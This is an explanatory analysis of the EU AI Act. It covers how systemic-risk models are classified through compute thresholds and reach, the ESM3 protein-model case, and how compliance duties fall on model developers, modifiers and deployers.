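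AI agents further weaken the link between people and requests. According to Rijo's account of the prospectus, Anthropic's Claude Cowork can read files, move between applications and carry out multi-step tasks. One instruction to such an agent may lead to hundreds of requests to the model. Almost anyone who uses an agent once would therefore exceed N, while someone who asks a chatbot a question every week might not.

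Agents also deal with people who have no account. Someone who reads an email that an agent sent for its user has only seen some output. If they reply and the agent answers, they have given the model an input and received a response, so they fall within Röttger and colleagues' definition. But they may not know that they are corresponding with an AI, and neither the developer nor the company running the agent has a user account in their name to count. A shopping platform can also miss a real customer if an agent buys shoes for them and the platform leaves it out of the count because it looks like a bot.

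## How the EU AI Act decides that a model poses systemic risk

The EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes from the amount of computation used in training. The European Commission can also add a model that it finds to have equivalent capabilities or impact. The number of users counts only towards the Commission's decision, and it is disputed whether wide use could be enough without advanced capabilities. Providers of models in this class must assess and reduce the models' systemic risks, in addition to meeting the duties that apply to every general-purpose model.

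### Two definitions

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so an unchanged model that meets it in 2026 may no longer meet it in 2028.

Article 3(65) uses that term to define systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues break the definition into three requirements:

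1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
2. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a model into the products that other companies build with it.

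A model's reach can help show that a risk has a significant impact on the EU market, but not that the risk comes from the model's advanced capabilities.

The word "market" is also a difficulty, because on a narrow, commercial reading, a model that discriminated against a minority might pose no systemic risk unless someone could show economic effects. Hacker and colleagues prefer to read "market" as including the rights that EU law protects, partly because the definition lists harm to fundamental rights as a cause of market impact.

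### The compute presumption

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) covers any model that has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. Point (b) covers a model that the Commission decides has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a). According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to meet point (a) if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

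A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter per training token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold of 10^25. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers that predates the final Code of Practice, puts the cost of reaching the threshold at tens of millions of euros.

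The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test and no users to count. But it is still an indirect measure. Recital 111 of the Act describes it as one of several approximations of capability and calls for the threshold to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve.

The rules for counting compute also leave a gap when developers train a small model on text generated by a larger one, as they often do. In its guidance, the European Commission tells them to count the computation used to generate that text, unless the text is publicly accessible, but not the computation used to train the larger model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens generated by a model with 100 billion parameters. At about two operations per parameter per token, generating the text takes 2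 × 10^23 FLOP, and the training takes another 1.8 × 10^23. The total is less than 4% of the threshold, however much the small model has learned from the large one.

If the small model matched the most advanced models, it would still meet point (a), which does not mention compute. But under its guidance, the Commission does not expect providers to notify it of models below 10^25 FLOP unless it has designated them. In practice, the presumption works almost as a cutoff, and the provider of a highly capable model below it may avoid the duties until the Commission notices the model.

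### Notification and objections

*Article 52* of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition in point (a) or learning that it will be met. A company that decides in January to start a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP must therefore give notice within two weeks of that decision, even if training lasts until summer. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of the model.

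The provider can object on two grounds. It can show that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, perhaps because the training was inefficient. Or it can accept that the model is highly capable but argue that, exceptionally, its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The provider must supply the evidence in either case. Its duties begin when the model meets the condition and end only if the Commission accepts the objection.

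Hacker and colleagues argue that safeguards can support such an objection, because a model must pose systemic risk, as Article 3(65) defines it, as well as have high-impact capabilities. A very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might then fall outside the class. The European Commission generally rejects this argument. In its view, safeguards can make a systemic risk acceptable but do not change the classification, so the provider has to show that the model would pose no systemic risk even without them. The Commission's position has a practical advantage, because if good safeguards took a model out of the class, these rules would no longer require the provider to maintain them.

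### Designation and the figure of 10,000

When the Commission considers a model under point (b), it must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII, the first four of which appear in Prighter's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a proxy such as cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
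- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and scalability, how well it learns new tasks and which tools it can use
- whether it has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach
- the number of registered end users

The annex does not assign weights to its seven criteria. It presumes that a model has a high market impact once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but market impact is only one of the criteria. Reaching that number therefore does not automatically classify a model as posing systemic risk, whereas exceeding 10^25 FLOP of training compute does unless the provider objects successfully. The annex sets no threshold for the number of end users.

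The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them later, including the reach criterion. In the compromise that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, the designation criteria were in Annex IXc, which already referred to "capabilities or impact equivalent" to those in the capability route. The idea of equivalent impact was therefore part of the political deal, not a product of later legal editing.

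The figure of 10,000 probably comes from the Digital Markets Act, which presumes that a platform service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it has at least 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU. The AI Act uses only the second number, and it counts registered businesses to which the provider has made the model available, whether or not they are active. A cloud company that adds a model to its catalogue might arguably make it available to thousands of business customers who never run it.

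The figure in the annex is also low for a popular model. If only 1% of OpenAI's more than two million business customers were in the EU, that would be over 20,000, more than twice the figure. The criterion can separate widely sold models from obscure ones, but it does little to distinguish the leading products from one another.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission can also change the criteria in Annex XIII through a delegated act, for example to raise the figure of 10,000 or set a figure for end users.

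### Could reach be enough?

The best argument for designating a model because of its reach is the Act's phrase "capabilities or an impact equivalent". The words "or an impact" would be redundant if only models with frontier capabilities could have an equivalent impact. Two recitals support this interpretation. Under Recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Under Recital 111, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

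The Commission has taken a similar view. In its early answers, the European Commission explained that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". (Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.)

The main argument against designating a model for its reach alone is that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A recital cannot override an article, and even Recital 111 supports both readings, since the sentence that mentions reach is based on the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". On this interpretation, the Commission can use Annex XIII to find dangerous models that the compute threshold misses, but cannot designate a model with ordinary capabilities just because it is popular.

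Much therefore depends on what "specific" means. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings:

| What must be specific to the most advanced models | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks | Excludes many serious risks, because older models also pose them |
| The level of risk, meaning a significantly higher combination of probability and severity | Includes a risk that older models pose, if the most advanced models make it significantly worse |
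| Only a link to capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if older models share them | Includes mass discrimination and false information, because generating text is enough |

Two invented examples show how the second reading works. Suppose an older model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1% to 1.1%, while a frontier model raises it to 3%. The danger is much greater with the frontier model, so the risk is specific. Suppose also that the older model gives harmful answers to 6% of medical questions and the frontier model to 4%. That risk is not specific, because it is lower with the frontier model. If people asked the frontier model a billion medical questions, it would give 40 million harmful answers, but under this reading they would not amount to a systemic risk.

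Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be broader but think the second reading prevails. That reading fits the Act's general definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and it fits the statement in Recital 110 that systemic risks increase with capabilities. They reject the third reading because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and very large amounts of compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation qualified. The Commission's guidelines also treat these capabilities as belonging to the most advanced models.

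Their argument about the definition is convincing, but it leaves the words "or an impact equivalent" with little effect. Those words are also in an article, so the rule about recitals cannot settle the conflict. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. Until it does, the Commission could designate a model because of its reach, but the provider would have a serious argument for annulling the decision.

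### What is risky and who is regulated

Hacker and colleagues think the Act confuses whether a risk is systemic with which companies should have to manage it. They would define systemic risk by the size and spread of the harm, whatever model causes it. Lawmakers could then limit the duties separately, using training compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size. Such limits could spare small firms, give companies a clear rule and let regulators concentrate on the most likely sources of harm. But models outside the limits are not necessarily safe. Hacker and colleagues point out that people have used image models well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of others.

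They also object to tying the definition to the "most advanced" models. When a better model appears, an older one can stop qualifying even if people use it as before. If progress slows and many models reach a similar level, it becomes unclear which are the most advanced. The fixed compute threshold reduces the first problem because a model above 10^25 FLOP stays in the class unless its provider objects successfully. However, the provider can object on the grounds that the model is no longer among the most advanced.

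The argument for a narrow scope is that it directs effort to the gravest risks. A regulator with limited staff can examine each model more closely if it covers fewer of them. An engineered epidemic could kill many people before anyone could respond, whereas developers can usually correct biased or inaccurate answers once they discover them. A broad scope could also require companies whose models do little harm to run expensive evaluations.

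This is a good reason to limit the number of covered companies, and Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may do so. It is a weaker reason for a narrow definition of systemic risk, because the definition also determines which harms a covered company must assess. The developer of a frontier model with a billion users must already carry out a full risk assessment. Requiring that assessment to cover harmful medical advice would not burden any small firm, but the second reading excludes this harm if older models are at least as bad.

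### An old chatbot with 50 million users

A hypothetical chatbot uses a model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that newer models beat on every important benchmark. The chatbot has 50 million registered users in the EU, and 12,000 EU businesses have registered to use the model through its API. Researchers find that the chatbot's answers consistently favour one side in several national elections.

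| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the model general-purpose? | Yes. It generates language, performs many tasks and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, the Commission's guide figure |
| Does the compute presumption apply? | No. Its training compute is 30% of the threshold |
| Does it match the most advanced models? | No |
| Must the provider notify the Commission? | No |
| Does Annex XIII presume a high market impact? | Yes, because of the 12,000 business users |
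| Can the Commission designate it? | Disputed |

If an equivalent impact is enough, the Commission has a plausible case, but it would still need evidence of that impact. Fifty million users could receive biased answers without many of them changing their votes, and eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. If the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, the case probably fails, because a frontier model could have the same bias. Of the three readings of "specific", only the third favours the Commission.

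The classification could change if the model had taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, even if its users and answers were the same. It would then automatically be classified as posing systemic risk, and the provider would have to prove that the model's capabilities had fallen behind those of the most advanced models. If the provider succeeded, the Commission would again have to base its case on the model's reach.

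The chatbot's age also matters because models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2027. A designation in 2026 might therefore have no practical effect for months.

The Digital Services Act offers another way to regulate the chatbot, because its threshold of 45 million monthly users does not depend on capabilities. The law applies only to certain kinds of service, but the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine. If the old chatbot also searches the web and enough of its registered users are active each month, the Commission might be able to treat it the same way.

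### ESM3, a powerful model without human language

A specialised model, by contrast, may have dangerous capabilities but no mass audience. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the larger ones are available only through an API with safety filters.

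Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They have not tested these subjective ratings in experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers doubt that current biological models add much real-world risk. Getting materials, using a laboratory and avoiding detection would remain serious obstacles.

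The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk only if it is a general-purpose model, and ESM3 may not qualify. Under the Commission's guidelines, the signs of a general-purpose model are training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, images from text or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also exclude models that specialise in playing chess or in modelling weather or other physical systems, and ESM3 seems similarly narrow.

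Qureshi and colleagues find support for the opposite view in the Act. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if they were trained on large amounts of data in a certain way, and ESM3 performs many different tasks within biology. Annex XIII also gives biological sequences as an example of an input or output. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models may also accept biological sequences, and the drafters could have meant those models rather than ones that handle only proteins.

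The compute figures are also less favourable than Qureshi and colleagues suggest. They attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, about ten times the guide figure of 10^23. But by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through its 771 billion training tokens would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so reaching the guide figure would take more than 15 passes. The published figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, much better. The version that anyone can download may therefore fail the Commission's compute test as well as its language test.

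Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 under Annex XIII, or revise its guidelines to recognise models that perform many tasks within one field. Lawmakers could amend Article 51 so that a model need not be general-purpose to be classified as posing systemic risk, or use other laws, such as export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term step but also want the Commission to revise its guidelines. Doing both makes sense because a designation that contradicted the Commission's own guidelines would be easier to challenge.

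Covering the chatbot and ESM3 would require different changes to the law. A user threshold could bring in the chatbot but would miss a protein model with a few thousand users. Broadening the definition of "general-purpose" could bring in the protein model, but the chatbot already meets the current definition.

### Reach in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice gives providers of models already classified as posing systemic risk a way to show that they have assessed and reduced those risks. It does not decide which models belong to that class. As Hacker and colleagues explain, its list of essential characteristics of systemic risk repeats the three requirements of Article 3(65), including the link to high-impact capabilities. A second list covers contributing characteristics, which include that the risk increases with the model's reach, develops quickly, compounds or is hard to reverse.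 Wide use can therefore make a systemic risk more serious without being what makes it systemic.

The Code then specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Some of these risks depend more on a model's reach than others. Mass manipulation depends heavily on how many people use a model, but a model can escape its developer's control before it has any public users. Unintended bias and ordinary factual errors are not on the list.

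The list was a compromise between participants in the negotiations who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention to discrimination and other violations of fundamental rights. The Code also requires providers to look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A provider could therefore identify large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that many will, because the Code so clearly emphasizes the four specified risks.

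### The position in December 2026

The July 2026 text of the Act, which includes that summer's amendments, still sets the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also designate models as posing systemic risk. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that, according to an internal document, the Commission had made the criteria for these designations a lower priority for the year.

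The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. By early December, neither such a list nor any designation based on Annex XIII had attracted wide attention. Enforcement had nevertheless begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes formal requests that the AI Office sent to providers on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The Office therefore already had a working view of which providers had such models. Without a public list, a company that builds on a model may have to ask the provider whether it is classified as posing systemic risk.

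## How the AI Act divides duties among developers, modifiers and deployers

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model is responsible for the model itself, while the companies that sell or use a finished system are responsible mostly for how it works in a particular setting. A company that changes a model or system enough takes over some of the provider's duties. Regulators commonly give a duty to one company rather than another because it can prevent the harm most cheaply, controls the model, knows how people use the model, or can pay for the damage.

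### Who is best placed to act

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi proposed that the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, should generally pay for it. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

Suppose a model sometimes gives the wrong dose of a children's medicine. Its developer could correct the error for €2 million, or each company with an app built on the model could add its own dose check for €20,000. The checks would cost €200,000 in total for ten apps and €20 million for 1,000. Correcting the model costs less once there are more than 100 apps. Wide use is therefore a reason to place duties on developers, even if it does not make any single use riskier.

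The result is different when a harm comes from one customer's circumstances. If a hospital's software displays milligrams as micrograms, the hospital can correct the label in an afternoon, whereas the developer would have to inspect every customer's screens to find the mistake.

An American court used similar reasoning in a 1932 case described in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). The case concerned a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same logic, an AI company could not justify skipping a cheap, useful safety test on the grounds that its competitors skip it too.

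Developers and deployers differ in what they control and what they know. The developer of a closed model is the only company that can retrain it or test it before anyone builds on it. The deployer decides who may use the system, which records to give it and whether a person checks its output. A developer may know from its tests that a model misreads tables, without knowing that a hospital has begun giving it tables of blood results. It therefore usually makes more sense to hold the developer responsible for faults and dangerous abilities in the model, and the deployer responsible for harm that depends on the setting in which it is used.

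Ability to pay matters because if a large claim would bankrupt a company, the company has little financial reason to prevent an even larger one. Such a claim is more likely to bankrupt a small app company than a large developer, but a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer too. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where US law caps the industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. The cap helps victims get compensation quickly but does nothing to limit the damage.

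Nuclear operators also remain liable for harm that other people cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues conclude that AI companies should likewise be responsible for harm caused by others' misuse of their systems. The comparison fits model theft well, since a developer guards its weights much as an operator guards a reactor. It fits misuse through a customer's app less well, because a reactor operator does not supply thousands of businesses whose products it never sees. If developers paid for all such harm, their customers would also have less reason to be careful.

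### What model providers owe

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write two sets of documents. The first describes the model's design, training, testing and energy use, and the AI Office can ask to see it. The second is for companies that want to build the model into their own systems, and it covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data. According to the European Commission, providers must supply this second set without waiting for a request.

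Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and those based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

The documents for downstream companies give them the information they need about the model. A company that makes a dosing app, for example, cannot judge whether a model suits the job without knowing what the developer trained it for and where it tends to fail. If the developer supplies too little information, the company can complain to the AI Office.

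Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four additional duties: to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce its systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and includes everything the same provider later does to the model. A provider must therefore keep its risk assessment current through every update.

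### How the Code turns duties into steps

Article 55 is brief, and most of the practical detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which sets out ten commitments on safety and security. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine in view of what they have done under it. Companies that do not sign have to show that their own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information.

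Suppose a developer notifies the Commission on 1 March that a new model will cross the compute threshold, and plans to release the model on 1 June. By 29 March, four weeks after the notification, it must have approved a framework that describes how it will assess risks and decide which are acceptable. Before release, it then goes through a cycle:

1. It identifies the systemic risks the model could pose and writes scenarios for each.
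2. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
3. It compares the results with limits that it set in advance, leaving a safety margin.
4. If a risk is unacceptable, it withholds or restricts the model or adds safeguards, and then repeats the assessment.

The developer must report the results to the AI Office by the time of release, though the Office may accept an interim report and allow another 15 business days for the full one. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use these samples to check whether a test measured what the developer intended. A weakness is that each company sets its own limits. It must justify them, but two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

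After release, signatories must still run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a set time or when more users gain access. They must also update the report if the model's use, or the way other companies build it into products, changes materially. For their most capable models, they must generally send the AI Office an update every six months.

A signatory can monitor its model in use by collecting feedback from users, paying people who report flaws, studying anonymised logs and watching public forums. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith, and it usually may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

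If a serious incident occurs, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

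A developer's time to report an incident starts when it learns that its model was involved. The Code requires a developer to monitor its model inside its own products, but it may not notice an incident in a customer's app. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to make reporting easy for downstream companies and to tell them where to send reports. That helps only if those companies notice the problem and choose to report it. A developer could require them to report in its contracts, so that the information reaches the company that can change the model.

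### When a modifier becomes a provider

According to CMS, a company that slightly fine-tunes someone else's model and sells it in its own branded chatbot is the provider of the chatbot but not of the model. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if it changes the model significantly. The European Commission treats using more than one-third of the original training compute as an indication of a significant change.

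Modifiers who do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it use one-third of 10^25 FLOP instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if that model has systemic risk, and one-third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The fallback for models with systemic risk would rise or fall with the Act's compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review of that threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year.

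A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

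Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that the rule applies only to other companies' modifications. It is not always obvious who made a modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the customer chooses the data, but the weights stay on the developer's computers. The Commission thinks control of the weights may be important in deciding who the modifier is. If the developer counts as the modifier, the result is another version of its own model, and the developer keeps all the duties.

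### The rule applied to a large model

Take a model with 500 billion parameters that its developer trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model presumptively poses systemic risk. One-third of that is 10^25 FLOP. Three companies then modify the model:

| Modification | Compute | Share of the original | Above one-third? |
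|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards with 10 million tokens of examples | 3 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.0001% | No |
| Specialising in medicine with 100 billion tokens | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1% | No |
| Broad further training on 4 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | Yes |

The company that removes the safeguards uses about 1/300,000 of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold. Yet its version could be far more dangerous than the one with 40% more training, because it will help with a cyberattack or a pathogen when the original would refuse. The number of tokens in the example is invented, but the company could use a thousand times as many and still be far below the threshold.

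*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the general criticism that a modification can substantially change a model's behaviour and risks without much compute. The guidelines do not mention removing safeguards, but they describe the one-third compute threshold as indicative, and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that a company that removes safeguards has become a provider, even if it used very little compute. The company would reply that the Commission tells modifiers in its published answers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and specifies the one-third threshold.

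The Code covers part of the gap by requiring developers that sign it to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks that use fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. Developers can foresee that someone will try to remove their safeguards, so it makes sense to require them to make removal difficult. But nobody yet knows how to make removal impossible once outsiders have the weights, and a duty on the developer does nothing to discourage another company from removing the safeguards.

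A modified model can also exceed the systemic-risk threshold without any company having the systemic-risk duties for it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The Commission counts the compute behind existing weights towards a new model's total, which is now 1.05 × 10^25. This is above the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model has the most advanced capabilities. But the second company added only 31% of the original compute, so under the one-third rule it is not a provider. The original developer would not have the duties either, because its own model is still below the threshold.

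A test based on behaviour would catch more of the dangerous cases, but it would create work for companies whose changes are harmless. A firm that fine-tuned a model on contracts would have to run safety tests to find out whether the rules applied to it, whereas it can calculate its compute in minutes. A narrower rule could avoid most of this work by treating anyone who knowingly removes safeguards from a model with systemic risk as its provider, however much compute they used.

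The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes this necessary. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave a publication date of 18 July 2025 and listed no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) is weak evidence of a revision. It gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text, and the second date is exactly a year after the original publication.

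The AI Office published new answers to common questions in 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, duties can shift under these answers depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control over the resulting system. Operational control would be a useful criterion alongside compute, because the company that offers a model without safeguards also decides who can use it.

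### If the developer excludes the EU

A developer outside the EU can become a provider under the AI Act through a customer's sales, even if it never offers its model there itself. Suppose an American developer licenses a model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into a tutoring app and sells the app in France. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the app is, so the American developer is the model's provider even if it did not know about the French sales.

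The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally ruling out distribution and use of its model in the EU, including in other companies' products. If the Singaporean company still sells the app in France, it becomes the provider of the model. It must then document how someone else trained the model and summarise training data it may never have seen. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also assess dangers that the developer is much better able to test.

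This rule gives duties to a company that knows little about the model and had no control over its training, so it makes more sense as a deterrent than as a division of work. The Singaporean company would probably choose another model or pay the developer to support sales in the EU. Without the rule, a developer could supply the whole European market through intermediaries and leave nobody responsible for the model.

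### When a deployer or distributor becomes a provider

The AI Act's rules for finished systems depend on what people use them for. Its category of high-risk AI systems covers uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A tool for ranking job applicants is normally high-risk even if it runs on a small, old model. The Act treats systemic risk from models separately, and a frontier model can pose such risk before anyone has chosen a use for it.

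The provider of a high-risk system has the heaviest duties, including assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Under Article 25, a distributor, deployer or other company takes over these duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, for example by retraining a CV-ranking tool in a way that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance.
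- It changes the purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk, as when a law firm uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

Compute plays no part in any of these. The law firm could become a provider by writing a few sentences of instructions.

Whether a law firm that uses a chatbot for hiring changes the system's intended purpose depends on how the chatbot's provider described it. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on high-risk systems. Mayer Brown explains that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The chatbot would then already be high-risk, and its provider would have the duties. If the provider had excluded hiring in its instructions and sales material, the firm using the chatbot for hiring would have changed its purpose.

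The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The Act already required the old provider to cooperate with the new one, but it was vague about what this meant. The amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires the old provider, where relevant, to supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing.

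These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence in the chatbot's terms can therefore keep it out of the high-risk category and free its provider from helping a customer that ignores the restriction. That is fair if the provider really does not want its chatbot used for hiring, but less fair if it knows that many customers use it that way and continues to take their money. The law firm would still have to prove that the chatbot was suitable, but would lack the information needed to do so.

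Companies that build high-risk systems from other firms' models are in a better position because they must have a written agreement with the supplier covering the information, technical access and help they need. The AI Office may publish template terms for these agreements. The companies can also use the documentation that model providers must provide under Article 53, unless the open-source exemption applies.

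A deployer that changes nothing still has duties when it uses a high-risk system. According to Osborne Clarke, it must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If using the system as instructed could still lead to harm, it must stop and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess how the system would affect people's fundamental rights. Distributors have lighter duties. They must check that a system has the required markings and documents, and stop selling it if they have reason to think it breaks the rules.

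These duties match what deployers know and control. A hospital that uses an AI system to decide which patients to see first knows how busy its wards are and which patients the system tends to misjudge. But its reports go to the system's provider, and the Act does not expressly require the provider to pass them to the developer of the underlying model. If 50 hospitals each report one odd result, and those reports are spread among five providers, the developer may never learn that the same fault caused all 50.

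### Too much upstream, or too little downstream?

Some critics think the Act gives developers too many duties. They argue that a general-purpose model has no particular use to assess until someone builds a product with it, and that a developer that has to imagine every possible use will spend heavily on unlikely dangers. In November 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating, France, Germany and Italy jointly argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI and leave model developers to follow codes of conduct. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, saying the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went beyond the Act.

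This objection is much stronger for harms that depend on the setting, such as a biased hiring decision, than for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, which is present in every product built on the model unless somebody blocks it. Leaving this to app companies would require thousands of them to repeat the same tests, which most could not afford. The Code also limits the burden to what a developer can reasonably foresee about the software around its model, so a company that releases a coding assistant does not have to predict every program that customers will write with it.

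Other critics argue that the Act places too little responsibility on downstream companies, and recent changes have strengthened their case. The duties for model providers began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Mayer Brown reports that the July amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in products such as medical devices. Even then, the high-risk duties will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. Until December 2027, a developer can be fined for failing to assess a model's systemic risks, while an employer that carelessly uses the same model to reject job applicants breaches none of the Act's high-risk rules, although it may breach discrimination or data protection law.

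Most mass-market chatbots will remain outside the high-risk category after those dates. People who ask them for relationship advice or political opinions are private users, so they are not deployers, and the company behind the app mainly has to make clear that they are talking to a machine. Responsibility for the slow, widespread harms that depend most on the number of users therefore falls largely on the model's provider, if the Act covers those harms at all.

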